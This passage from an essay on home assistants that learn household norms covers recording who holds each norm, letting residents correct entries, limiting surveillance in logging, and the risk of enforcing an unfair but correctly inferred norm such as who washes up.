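An assistant with a memory can overgeneralise even if it doesn't mine norms. Suppose Ben says, "No shoes in the hall, please," and the assistant saves this as "Shoes are not allowed in the hall." The saved sentence doesn't mention Ben, so a month later the assistant applies the rule to Iris. The language models that Wynn and colleagues tested made a related mistake when they copied individual members' habits along with the group's norm.

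The assistant can avoid this by storing who holds each norm and what the evidence is. For the shoe rule, it would need two entries:

| Field | Ben's norm | Possible house norm |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Shoes off in the hall | Shoes off in the hall |
| Who holds it | Ben | Not yet known |
| Whom it would bind | Everybody | All ten residents |
| Evidence | Nine complaints and a direct request | Eight of ten comply, but only one of five thinks that most others expect it |
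| Status | Confirmed by Ben | Candidate norm |
| What the assistant may do | Keep its own robot's wheels clean | Mention, if a guest asks, that many residents take their shoes off |

Residents should be able to see and correct these entries, but what each resident can correct should depend on whose norm it is. Ben can change or delete his own norm, but he should not be able to turn it into a house rule by himself. Jonas should not be able to abolish a house rule by denying that it exists, because his denial is only one more answer about the group.

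π-NoCCHIO allows a human operator to switch a norm on or off, whatever the avatars' arguments. Alcaraz suggests excluding the most sensitive norms from this, mainly because an attacker could misuse it. In a shared house, the operator would probably be the resident who owns the account, who could then change the rules for everyone else.

Letting users correct entries won't be enough. Abdi and colleagues found that people were most willing to let companies have their data if they could review or delete it, but noted that users seldom do. A wrong entry could therefore remain for years unless the assistant raises it.

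The assistant should therefore ask before it applies a rule to anyone new, starting with the people whom the rule would burden. It should ask when nobody is in a hurry, because a resident with her arms full may agree just to get the door open. It could also leave the matter to the people involved. Cobb, Bhagavatula and Garrett (2021) studied people affected by smart-home devices that belong to others, including in homes they enter for work. They were interested in technical solutions, but they also often imagined talking openly with the owner. For the shoes, the assistant might suggest that the residents talk about it.

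### Learning with less surveillance

Recording names makes it possible to tell the lax house from the divided one, but the log also shows when Hugo gets home from his night shift and how often Gita stays out.

The assistant doesn't need to keep most of this. The two-layer model estimates a resident's compliance rate from just two totals, how often she complied and how often she didn't. Twenty entries per resident are comfortably enough for a house of ten, so about three weeks of logging would do if everyone comes in once a day. The assistant could then delete the 200 entries, keep the 20 totals and stop recording. If the rule might apply only in wet weather, the assistant could keep separate totals for wet and dry days. But nobody could later test an explanation they hadn't thought of in advance.

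Replacing names with codes would not affect the model either, because it needs only a way to link each person's entries. But codes offer little protection in such a small group, because anyone who lives in the house could work out which code belongs to the person who comes home at six in the morning.

Complaints are more sensitive than records of compliance, because they reveal who is annoyed with whom. The assistant should use only complaints that people choose to send it, and should not listen for arguments between residents. It should leave guests out of the log, since they haven't agreed to take part and their behaviour reveals little about the residents' expectations.

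A system can often ask people about their norms instead of monitoring them, but it also needs to protect their answers. If an assistant tells a group of five that they all agreed, everyone learns what each person said.

π-NoCCHIO protects privacy at a later stage. The trained agent no longer needs the avatars, so the designer can remove them before people start using the system. If the agent later causes an accident, investigators could reconnect them to find out which norms applied, and Alcaraz thinks they should need authorisation similar to a search warrant. However, removing the avatars does nothing to protect the data used to build them, and it prevents residents from checking the arguments for themselves.

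### When a common practice should not become a rule

Suppose the log shows that the women in the house wash up on nine evenings out of ten, and that people grumble when one of them doesn't. A mining program could infer that the women must wash up, and it may be right, since the residents may well expect this of one another. But if the assistant then reminds Gita about the dishes and never Hugo, it helps to enforce an unfair arrangement, even if it has inferred the norm correctly.

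Better inference wouldn't resolve this objection, because the program has inferred the norm correctly. A majority practice also may not reflect what the majority wants, as with the men in Riyadh who misjudged one another's views on women's work. Rader (2023), in *Data Privacy and Pluralistic Ignorance*, found something similar in an online experiment with 746 people. Participants' beliefs about what others do and think influenced whether they would use mobile devices in ways that could reveal sensitive information, but they also reported concern about privacy. A program that observed only their choices could mistake those choices for approval.

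Alcaraz acknowledges that his agent does not judge the norms it follows. He contrasts it with agents designed for machine ethics, which have to recognise unethical situations. His architecture does allow objections, because one stakeholder's avatar can attack a norm that another supports. A legal avatar could contain the argument that assigning chores by sex is discriminatory, which would defeat the washing-up rule. But somebody would have to think of this argument before training the agent.

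Some fields have an outside standard for judging common practice, but a shared house has none for deciding who should do the dishes. In medicine, protocols rest on clinical evidence, and Li and colleagues note that people's impressions of good practice can be wrong. For example, a patient who survives a serious heart condition without a recommended procedure may conclude that nobody needs it.

A designer who ignored local norms would not avoid the problem, because she would have to use some other rules, probably her own, and newcomers would still get into trouble for breaking norms the assistant hadn't told them about. The objection is much stronger against enforcing a mined norm than against learning it. An assistant can keep its own vacuum quiet at night, or answer a newcomer's question about what people expect, without putting much of a burden on anyone. Before it reminds people of a rule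 or refuses a request because of one, it should have the agreement of those who would bear the burden. Until the ten residents have agreed on a washing-up rota, for example, it should remind either all of them or none.
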